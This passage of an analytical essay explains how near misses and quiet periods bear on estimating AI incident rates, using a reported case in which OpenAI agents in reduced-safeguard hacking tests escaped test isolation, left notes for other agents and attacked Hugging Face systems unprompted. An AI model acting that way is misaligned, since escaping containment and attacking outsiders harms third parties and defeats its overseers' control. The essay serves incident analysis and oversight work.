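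Research on near misses helps explain why organisations fix a fault and change nothing else. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in each version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that a near miss can make people more careful if it reminds them how close they came to disaster.

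OpenAI's warnings in May and June were near misses of this kind. Suppose an observer starts with the loosely held estimate of 0.5 incidents a year and updates it at the end of June using the previous two months. If the observer counts only harm to outsiders, there were no incidents and the estimate falls to 0.46. If the observer counts the late-May observations and the June alert as one escape each, the estimate for escapes rises to 1.4 a year. The two warnings probably shared a cause, so 1.4 may be too high, but the estimate based on harm fell less than two weeks before the attack, when it should have risen. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It now expects responders to pause the activity behind one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

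### What a quiet period shows

A period without incidents is usually weak evidence of a lower rate. In the earlier comparison between two and three incidents a year, six months with no reported incidents lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 38%. That assumes every incident becomes public. If only one in five does, the probability falls only to 48%.

No public report appeared for nine weeks after an agent first left a note for others on 12 May. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. Alexander asks how many similar events remain unknown, since OpenAI may have confessed partly because law enforcement was already investigating.

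A lack of incidents is especially weak evidence about rare events. A year without one rules out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above three a year. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi retells Alexander's story of a security guard who comes to assume that every noise is the wind. If robbers come once every 20 years on average, a guard has a 22% chance of never meeting one in a 30-year career. In that case his assumption would never be wrong, even though it would have made him useless to his employer if robbers had come.

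A week without incidents was weaker evidence of safety while OpenAI had some of its training paused than when its agents were running at full scale, because there were fewer opportunities for an incident to occur.

### Questions for the next incident

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to establish, including which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could make the basic facts public sooner. The table adds questions about frequency and reporting, and gives the answers for the Hugging Face incident.

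| Question | What the answer helps to judge | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What happened that nobody had shown to be possible? | Possibility | Agents attacked another company without instructions, but there is no public evidence that they copied a model out |
| How many agents were running, and in what conditions? | Frequency | Tens of thousands, in hacking tests with reduced safeguards |
| Which safeguards were on, and which of those failed? | Whether the result applies to ordinary use | The isolation of the test failed, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning |
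| Had staff seen milder versions? | Frequency, including near misses | Yes, from late May |
| When did it happen, and when did it become public? | Pace | The attack began on 11 July, and the public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Who found it, and did anyone have to report it? | How many other incidents may be unknown | The victim disclosed it first, and OpenAI published its detailed account voluntarily |
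| Does it share a cause with other incidents? | How much each one adds | Partly, since cheating on tests is common to many models |
| Would the planned fix have stopped it? | Whether the old rate still applies | OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught it, but METR did not assess the fixes |
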